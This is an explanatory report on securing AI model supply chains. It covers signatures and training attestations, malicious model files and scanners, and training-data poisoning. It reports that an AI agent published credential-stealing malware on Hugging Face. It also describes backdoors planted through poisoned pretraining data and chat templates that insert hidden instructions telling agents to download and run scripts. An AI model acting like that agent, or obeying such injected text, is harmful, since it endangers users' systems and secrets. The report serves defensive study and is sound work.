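A signature on a finished model can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. To detect that, a verifier needs a record of how the model was made. *Software attestations*, from the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) project, describes attestations as a more general form of signing. A plain signature ties an identity to a file, and an attestation adds a claim, such as "this service produced this file from these inputs".

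SLSA specifies that such a claim for a software build should cover who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of the dependencies. The in-toto framework supplies the format and, according to its documentation, a set of standard claim types for common uses. A buyer's software can read these claims and automatically apply a rule, such as rejecting any model that didn't come from example-lab's own training service.

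Attestations are more useful in a chain. Suppose one attestation records that data preparation produced a file with the hash 88aa…, and the next records that training started from a file with the hash 88ab…. Each attestation may be valid, but the different hashes show that someone changed or replaced the data between the steps. With in-toto, a project can also state in advance who should carry out each step and in what order, so a verifier can notice if a step is missing.

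Four research systems apply these ideas to AI, and they differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust. *AIBoMGen*, a prototype from Ghent University, runs the training itself so that the record comes from a neutral party. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tracks a model from data processing to deployment and stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's log. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) produces signed evidence for individual statements on a model card, such as the model's accuracy on a certain test. TAIBOM (Safronov and colleagues) is designed to link signed descriptions of data, code, settings and weights across organisations.

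| System | What it captures | What a verifier has to trust | Special hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Datasets, base model, settings, software environment, finished model and logs of one training job | The platform's operator, code and signing key | None | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job |
| Atlas | Hashes of inputs and outputs, and a record of each change to data or model | The chip maker, the log's operator and the verification service | Intel TDX | Under 8% of training time |
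| Laminator | Make-up of a dataset, training run, test results, single answers | The chip maker and whoever approves the datasets and measuring programs | Intel SGX | At most 0.32% for training |
| TAIBOM | Signed hashes of data, code, settings and weights, and the links between them | The dataset providers and everyone who signs | None | Not reported |

AIBoMGen keeps its users from interfering by letting them upload data, a model and settings but not run their own code. The prototype supports only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, so the retailer couldn't fine-tune a language model on it. It signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole the key could produce convincing records for every customer. The paper suggests separate keys for each organisation in a real service. It evaluates security by reasoning about possible attacks and doesn't report trying them.

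### What special hardware adds

Atlas and Laminator use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter from outside. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of its code. In Laminator, the program then trains the model and hashes the dataset, the settings and the finished weights. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes and the code's hash. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the code's hash matches an approved training program.

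Hardware attestation helps most when a company trains its model on someone else's computer. With AIBoMGen, a dishonest platform administrator could change the training code and still sign a normal-looking record. In a trusted execution environment, the changed code would have a different hash, and the verifier would reject it. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation confirms which computation took place, not whether it was correct. The approved program could still contain mistakes or train on bad data. Attackers have also extracted secrets from the chips that provide these environments, and a leaked attestation key would let them forge attestations.

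The measured time overheads look low but are hard to compare. AIBoMGen adds 0.39 seconds (3 per cent) to a 13-second training job and 0.38 seconds (less than 0.2 per cent) to one that takes almost four minutes. These are tiny jobs, and larger files take longer to hash. In Laminator's tests, hashing 2 megabytes of training data took about 6 milliseconds and hashing 100 megabytes took 1.1 seconds.

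Laminator's figures also leave out the slowdown from using the protected hardware, because Duddu and colleagues compared training with and without attestation inside the protected area. One text model with about 2 million parameters, tiny by current standards, took 59 hours to train there on an ordinary processor, and attestation added only an eighth of a second. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the protected area slowed fine-tuning of models like Llama 2 by less than 10 per cent, which suggests that the slowdown can be tolerable. They describe their own figure for Atlas, based on fine-tuning two small models, as preliminary.

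Attesting single answers adds much more time in relative terms, but it would let a customer check that an answer came from a particular model. That could be valuable to companies that rent a model and never see its files. In Laminator, a signed statement from the chip added between 39 and 3,955 per cent to the time for one answer, mostly because the test models answered in a fraction of a second. In a faster variant, the chip attests a signing key once, and that key then signs each answer. The paper lists the added time for this variant as 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, apparently without multiplying by 100, since the times in the same table work out to 17 to 117 per cent. Even so, the largest delay was only about a tenth of a second.

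Most AI training runs on graphics processors, but Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting them is still limited. Atlas does protect data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor. Duddu and colleagues ran everything on ordinary processors and planned to add Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that can work with a trusted execution environment. Mathematical proofs could replace special hardware, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training a very simple model on about 262,000 records and proving the result took 72 seconds for a single pass through the data.

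### Five ways to deliver the wrong model

The table shows how the retailer's checks would fare against five attacks.

| Attack | Does checking the signature catch it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution in transit | Yes | A hash from a trusted source |
| Look-alike name | Only if the retailer specifies the real publisher | An approved list of exact names |
| Reused account name | Only if the signing identity doesn't pass to the new owner | The commit hash in the AIBOM |
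| Stolen signing identity | No | The publisher watching the log |
| Compromised training machine | No | Attestation of the training run, in some cases |

**Substitution in transit** is the easiest to catch, because an attacker on the network or at the download site can replace every file but can't sign the replacements as example-lab.

**A look-alike name** sends the user to the wrong publisher. An attacker registers "examp1e-lab", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, uploads a malicious model and signs it correctly under that name. Verification succeeds if the engineer copies the expected identity from the model's page, but fails if the engineer takes it from the retailer's own list of approved publishers. Registering names that people might type by mistake is called typosquatting, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites a 2025 study of it on Hugging Face.

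A public log doesn't solve this problem, since it would accurately record the signature from examp1e-lab. It also doesn't show where a file was downloaded from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a publisher who uploads the same signed file to two download sites leaves identical signatures on both, and that SLSA records and SBOMs don't cover the route from builder to user either. This is harmless if the file is the right one, but a company that wants to accept models only from its internal hub can't enforce that rule with signatures alone.

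**A reused account name** is harder to spot because the name is correct. Suppose example-lab closes its account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name. Any program that downloads the latest version of base-7b by name will then get the stranger's model. The retailer has some protection because its AIBOM records the commit hash 3f9c2e1. A request for that version will fail if the stranger's repository doesn't contain it.

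Whether a signature helps depends on how the signer is identified. If example-lab signed through its own login service, the stranger can't do the same. But if the hub certifies accounts by name, as it might when it signs uploads, the stranger could get a valid signature as "example-lab". *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* lists unique identities as one of the assumptions behind identity-based signing. A hub could keep identities unique by never reissuing a name, or by giving each account a permanent number and including it in the certificate.

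An attacker with **a stolen signing identity** can sign a model as example-lab, and the model will pass the signature check. A rogue insider can also pass off new models as the company's own. Sigstore's log makes this visible but doesn't prevent it, although Sigstore says that monitoring the log does. Someone at example-lab has to watch the log for signatures the lab didn't intend, and then warn users. The retailer would be safe if it kept the version whose hash it had already recorded, but exposed if it installed the new version before the warning.

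Withdrawing a bad signature is also difficult. The certificate has expired by then, so cancelling it has no effect, and users need to learn which signature to reject. Safronov and colleagues leave recalling attestations in TAIBOM to future work.

A signature can protect against a stolen upload account only if the publisher signs before uploading. In the LiteLLM attack, the attackers had a token that let them upload new versions to PyPI. If LiteLLM's release process had signed each version and users had checked for that signature, the token alone would not have been enough, although attackers who also controlled the release process could have signed their version. When a hub signs automatically at upload, whoever steals an author's account gets the signature too. This is a good reason to follow CoSAI's advice and sign as early as possible, preferably at the end of training, even if the hub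 adds its own signature later.

A compromised training machine produces a bad model before anyone signs it. Google states that its guarantee assumes trustworthy training infrastructure. AIBoMGen would detect changes to the model after the platform signed it, but not changes to the training by an attacker who broke out of the container (the isolated area where a job runs). Atlas and Laminator could expose changed code if the verifier knows which code to expect. All of them would accept poisoned data added to the dataset before they hashed it.

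A valid signature is evidence of a model's origin, not its safety. If example-lab itself puts something malicious in base-7b, the signature will still be valid and every hash will still match.

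## Malicious code in model files

To discover malicious code that a publisher has put in its own model, someone has to inspect the files or watch what they do. Investigators found the recent malicious models on Hugging Face this way, not by reading documentation.

### Why a downloaded model can run code

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based and code-based ones. Data-based formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, store values in a fixed layout, which the loading program only reads. Code-based formats, such as pickle, store instructions that the loading program runs to rebuild the model. Honest publishers use these instructions to recreate a model's layers, but an attacker can use them to run malicious code as soon as someone loads the file.

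Some repositories also include Python scripts, usually because the model has an unusual design. The widely used transformers library runs these scripts if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that the scripts have the same privileges as any other Python program on the computer. A company can't treat every script as an attack, because honest publishers include them too.

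Chat templates are a less obvious danger. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that a GGUF file contains the template as well as the weights, and that someone can change the template without access to the model's training. A template normally can't run commands on the computer, but it can add text that the user never sees. If the model is part of an agent with permission to run commands, it may act on that text.

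### What safer formats removed and what they left

The safetensors and GGUF formats store weights without executable instructions, but repositories that use them can still contain scripts and templates. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that the safetensors loader rejects a file if the declared weights don't fill it exactly. Programs that run GGUF models, however, read only the parts listed in the file's header, so they ignore anything an attacker adds at the end.

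Pickle also remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A restricted loader makes pickle safer by allowing only approved functions, but it rejects some harmless models. One such loader, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. In its evaluation, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. A user whose model won't load may be tempted to turn the protection off.

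### Five models in 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and published the results the next day. Five GGUF models from two accounts were malicious, and they had a combined 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as the report explains, although the headline uses the word "victims". Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

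The first account, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows program behind the weights of two models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates, then replaced them on 26 November so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would start the hidden program, though loading the model didn't start it.

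The second account, timdedid, aimed three identical models at AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün found the models by analysing their files without running them, in a scan that covered 572,184 chat templates. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alert on the live files. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*), and many language models are larger.

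Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had known about this kind of attack for more than a year. Pillar Security told them about poisoned templates in June 2025. TechIntelPro reports that neither classed the templates as a direct vulnerability and that both left users to vet models themselves. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November 2026.

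Düzgün's count of five malicious models covers only GGUF models, so it is not the total for Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the scan found about one malicious repository in 45,000. Other investigators found more attacks that used pickle files and loading scripts.

### An AI agent that published malware

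One of those investigations came out the same week. On 24 November the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had been publishing models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and uploaded a fake model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The model's code collected secrets from any server that loaded it and sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

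Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine during a test and published its API key and database password. JFrog used the leaked data to identify the agent, but not the person directing it.

The fake model combined a loading script, malicious pickle files and a harmful template. By default, PyTorch, a common AI framework, blocks such pickle files from version 2.6 onwards, and the transformers library runs templates in a restricted environment, which can stop harmful ones. Neither default protects a user who has allowed the repository's scripts to run. Five hours later, the same account used a new name to publish a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

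A month earlier, Pluto Security had uncovered a larger campaign that also relied on loading scripts. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained a cryptocurrency miner instead of a model. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the harmful Python code. Pluto found the first wave through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account.

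The attackers' mistakes therefore helped investigators in both cases, as a bug did in the LiteLLM attack. More careful attackers may be harder to find.

### How scanners work and how often they are wrong

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it uses with a list. ModelScan has a denylist of dangerous functions, Fickling has an allowlist of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. The main difficulty is that harmless and malicious models can use the same function. For example, many image-recognition models use a standard Python function to fetch their own components while loading, and all three scanners flag it because an attacker could use it.

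Two newer tools analyze what the code does. Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, traces a pickle file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether they fit normal loading. ModelShield, which Ali and Case (2026) present in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, runs the model in a separate process and monitors its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm when a series of requests matches one of 195 patterns, such as reading a secret key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

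Qin and colleagues tested 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, and Ali and Case tested 252 harmless and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Misses, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Ali and Case | Misses, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
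| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 44.0% |

Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner couldn't analyse when calculating its miss rate, which makes some miss rates look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious models and failed to scan about nine others, so it caught only about 76 of the 92 malicious models. PickleScan's miss rate of 0 per cent also leaves out seven malicious models that it couldn't scan.

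The two studies also disagree about the same files. Qin and colleagues included Ali and Case's 336 models in their test, after correcting one label. Judging by their figures, PickleScan raised roughly 95 false alarms on the harmless models among these, while Ali and Case counted 16. The studies differ even more on how many malicious models Fickling missed. Ali and Case report that Fickling failed to read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. The teams may also have used different versions or settings, or counted a "suspicious" result differently. Buyers shouldn't rely on either set of error rates without testing the scanner on their own models.

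ModelShield's 37 misses are less alarming than the percentage suggests. Sixteen of the missed models only printed a message, and others contained broken code or needed Windows. Ali and Case count a model as malicious only if it does something harmful while they observe it. This avoids false alarms but could miss code that activates only on a particular input. It would probably also miss the Mir2k models, which cause harm only when a user runs the command they print.

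DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that caused no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO takes about 4 seconds per model and ModelShield typically takes 12, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. Both are still practical for a company that adopts a few models a month.

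Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 recent models from three platforms and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29 per cent of the 41, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. The comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

Malicious models are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate causes a lot of work. At the rate Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, about four in 10,000 models would be malicious. In scanning those 10,000 models, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms, given its false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent. PickleScan would raise about 630 at the false-alarm rate Ali and Case measured, or 2,870 at the rate Qin and colleagues measured.

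Large counts of flagged models are a poor measure of the number of attacks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million Hugging Face models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Qin and colleagues checked all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories, and every one was harmless.

### What documentation would have added

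An AIBOM can help a scanner detect malicious files if it gives the scanner something to compare them with. A declared list of files and formats would have made the weightless models easy to spot. The name "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" implies a billion weights, which take up about 500 megabytes even at half a byte each. A program could reject any supposed language model whose declared weights are missing or far too small. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a 10.2-kilobyte file gave an attacker remote control of the computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, while Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or hadn't finished.

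A file list would have added less in the Mir2k case, because the attacker hid the program inside a file that belonged on the list. The GGUF header already specifies where the weights should end, so a scanner can find extra data without an AIBOM. A hash of the whole file would still match, because it would have been computed with the hidden program included.

Checking who the publisher was would have given users a useful warning. Mir2k was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon. The account in the JFrog case changed its name but kept its account number, so an AIBOM should record both the name and the number.

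If the documentation names a model's base model, a defender can compare the two models' hashes, but this only helps for parts that should be identical. All five models in the November scan were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had changed them to refuse fewer requests. Their weights would differ from the originals' even if the publisher were honest. Publishers usually have no reason to change the template, so comparing it with the original developer's would be more revealing. That comparison requires a separate hash for the template in the AIBOM, since a GGUF file's overall hash also covers the weights.

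Cornelißen advises teams to record the commit and hash of each version they have checked and to distribute exactly that file. A team that did this with a Mir2k model before 26 November would have avoided the later template but would still have had the hidden program on its computers, because the program was there from the start.

### Finding the copies afterwards

An AIBOM helps less with detecting a malicious file than with recalling it, which means finding and removing every copy after someone has exposed it. When Hugging Face disables a repository, the copies already on users' computers remain there. Downloads of the five models also continued after Düzgün's report, reaching 2,807 by 28 November according to Faisal. The download counter does not show who has those copies.

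Cornelißen showed that a hash can be used to identify a renamed copy of a model. On 29 November, one of the timdedid models was still available under a different name on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen matched the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing to the one Düzgün had published, without needing to download the model. A company could also search its AIBOMs for a published hash, including those for old versions of its systems.

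A company searching for these models needs the hash of every malicious version, because Mir2k replaced each model's template twice and each replacement changed the hash of the whole file. Searching only for the latest hash would miss the earlier copies, which contain the hidden program but not the command that starts it. The company should also search by repository name.

A match shows that the company had the file, but not whether anyone ran the hidden program. Investigators still have to examine the computer and the agent's command logs.

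### Publishers who lie

A dishonest publisher can easily produce neat documentation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. Its loading script installed malware that stole information from Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository became the top trending one, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated both numbers.

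A program that generates AIBOMs from model cards would have given the fake nearly the same record and completeness score as the original. The attackers could also have openly listed the malicious script with its correct hash and signed everything under their own identity.

Supporters of documentation can reply that software can check a publisher's statements about a file against the file itself. ModelShield already compares a model's declared metadata with the framework it detects, and looks for suspiciously small files and embedded programs. A tool that compares weights may also reveal that a publisher has named a false base model.

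Declarations would be particularly useful for loading scripts. A scanner can't treat every script as suspicious, but if the publisher has declared that the model needs no scripts, any script in the repository contradicts the declaration, and Hugging Face could block the model automatically. An attacker could avoid this by declaring the script, but a company could then require an engineer to read every declared script before anyone runs it.

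These checks work only for facts that a program can test against the files. A program can't determine from the files alone why someone wrote a script or which documents they left out of the training data. The checks also can't do much to punish someone who lies. An established supplier could lose a contract over a signed false statement, but an anonymous attacker can abandon the account and open another. After Hugging Face removed the accounts in the Pluto Security case, 19 new malicious repositories appeared within days.

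## Training-data records and data poisoning

An attacker can change how a model behaves without touching its files, by planting text that a developer will later train on. The poisoned model contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the developer will sign it in good faith.

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. For example, an attacker might change the labels on training examples so that the model learns wrong answers. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists single words, sentences and writing styles that researchers have used as triggers. Suppose a contributor to the shop-dialogues dataset adds conversations in which the assistant promises a refund to anyone who writes "cobalt umbrella". The retailer's model could learn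 that rule, and the engineers' tests wouldn't reveal it unless one of them included the phrase.

How much records can help depends partly on how much poison there is to find.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That requirement would have protected large models, which train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

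The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

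The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, which is higher for more random text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

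Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiment shows that a large dataset dilutes poisoned data less than people had hoped, but it doesn't establish 250 poisoned documents as the threshold for every backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a helpful assistant. In a separate test, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually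 weakened this backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers have to choose their documents first and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Defenders have this advantage only if they kept the data and can tell where each part came from.

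### Follow-up experiments in 2026

An attacker who needs 250 documents in a training set first has to get them there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a model. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and put simulated comments through the steps that developers use to extract and filter text:

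```
page has a comment section                 3.4%
comment survives conversion to plain text  71.9%
page passes the filters                     5.5%
all three                                   0.13%
```

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. The team posted nothing on live sites, so these figures don't account for comments that moderators and spam filters would have removed.

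Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data removed much of it, especially from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters by poisoning only the first stage of training. They then turned the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent could issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. It did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared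 with 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters.

That success took about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250, and they made up 0.1 per cent of the training text. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. This second result comes from a single training run.

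| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained from scratch | 13 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Preference for one company | Running an attacker's script |
| Amount of poison | 100 to 500 documents | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | About 2,500 to 500,000 documents |
| After clean post-training | Not tested | Weaker, especially in larger models | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |

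The two follow-ups reached different conclusions about model size, possibly because later training overwrites a general preference more easily than a fixed command tied to a trigger. Neither team tested that explanation, and all of their models were small.

The results from Hu and colleagues also suggest that poisoned documents are hard to spot by reading them. The most effective ones were ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software change which mentioned that a certain path triggers a certain command. An inspector could easily mistake that for genuine documentation. General benchmarks didn't expose the poisoning either. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one scored 58.3.

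### Hashing data that stays on the web

Many image datasets list each image's web address and caption instead of including the image itself. People who train models download the images later, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit this delay. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses.

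For each dataset the team studied, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, 0.01 per cent is roughly 40,000 images. In a simulation, replacing only 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and monitored the requests they received. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

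A hash for each image prevents this substitution:

1. The maintainer downloads an image while compiling the dataset and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the address and caption.
3. Anyone who later downloads the image computes the hash again.
4. If the two differ, the download program discards the image.

The hash check catches every substitution, but it also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing by a website. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62 per cent of the available images. As far as anyone knows, all of those mismatches were false alarms. When the team had looked for signs of an attack on the same dataset, the only suspicious domain they found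 belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

Using a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the data, but attackers can design a poisoned image with the same hash as the original. Storing a copy of every image would avoid the problem, though it can be expensive and raise copyright and privacy concerns.

Publishing hashes also only helps if downloaders check them. Two older datasets of faces, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the team warned maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The team also added optional hash verification to img2dataset, the most widely used download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

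Hashes don't help if the data was already poisoned when the maintainer computed them. Wikipedia, which many developers use for training, publishes a snapshot of its English articles twice a month and copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and anyone who later checks the snapshot against its hash will find that they match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way if Wikipedia took no countermeasures, such as blocking the accounts behind the edits.

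The edit history is the useful record for defending against this attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back for a day, then applying the corrections trusted moderators made in that time. Of the bad edits that volunteers eventually catch, they undo about half within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day. The delay would therefore cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

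### Testing or dropping one source

If a dataset has source labels, a defender can judge a contributor's data as a group. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed an early method for doing so:

1. Group the training examples by where they came from, such as a contributor, a sensor or a website.
2. Train one model with a group's data and another without it.
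3. Test both models on data that the defender trusts.
4. Drop the group if the model does better without it.

Grouping helps because a single poisoned example may barely affect a model's accuracy, while all the examples from one malicious contributor may affect it noticeably. Baracaldo and colleagues also described a version for defenders who have no trusted data. They reported that their approach achieved a higher detection rate than existing methods did, but their experiments long predate today's large language models.

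The method is weak against backdoors because it relies on a loss of accuracy, and a well-made backdoor causes none until someone uses the trigger. If the defenders of shop-dialogues trained a model without the malicious contributor's conversations, it would probably score about the same as a model trained with them, so they would keep the conversations. The method would work only if their test questions included the trigger, "cobalt umbrella", and they would have no reason to include it unless they already knew about the attack.

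Training a separate model for each source is also expensive. The retailer could afford it for a small fine-tuning set, but nobody is likely to retrain a large base model for each of thousands of websites.

Source labels are more useful once a defender has another reason to distrust a contributor. If the maintainers of shop-dialogues learned that someone had hijacked an account, they could remove everything submitted from it without having to identify the poisoned conversations. They would also lose some honest data, but usually not enough to matter much. They can do this only if they recorded who contributed each conversation, and according to the retailer's AIBOM, many contributors to shop-dialogues are unknown.

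*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes cryptographic checks on data before training, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed on the way from its source. This would stop an outsider from tampering with a contributor's data. A contributor could still submit poisoned data under their own name, but the record of where the data came from would make them easier to identify later.

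### How much a suspect source narrows the search

Suppose a base model's training data consists of 300 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and the developer has time to inspect 10,000. With N documents in total, k of them poisoned, and n inspected at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is approximately:

```
P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n
```

The expression in brackets is the chance that one randomly chosen document is clean. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all the inspected documents are clean. For the whole dataset:

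```
P = 1 − (1 − 250/300,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.8%
```

Now suppose the developer's records point to a suspect source, such as one forum, which supplied 3 million of the documents and all of the poison:

```
P = 1 − (1 − 250/3,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 57%
```

Inspectors reading the same number of documents are about 70 times as likely to succeed if they read only those from the forum. For a 95 per cent chance of success, they would need to read about 36,000 documents from the forum, compared with 3.6 million from the whole dataset.

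The calculation assumes that the developer already suspects the right source and that inspectors recognise poison when they see it. The advantage shrinks quickly if either assumption fails, or if the attacker has used several sources:

| Situation | Chance of finding any poison among 10,000 documents |
|---|---|
| All the poison is in the suspect source and inspectors recognise it | 57% |
| Half of the poison is elsewhere | 34% |
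| Inspectors recognise only one poisoned document in five | 15% |
| The attacker spread the poison evenly over 100 sources of this size | 0.8% |
| The suspect source is innocent | 0% |

The case with 100 sources is the most worrying because an attacker who posts comments on thousands of unrelated sites would spread the poison this way. Labels that give only the website would then be no better than no labels. Other details, such as the account that posted the documents or the week they appeared, might still connect them, but a developer's text-extraction program may have discarded those details.

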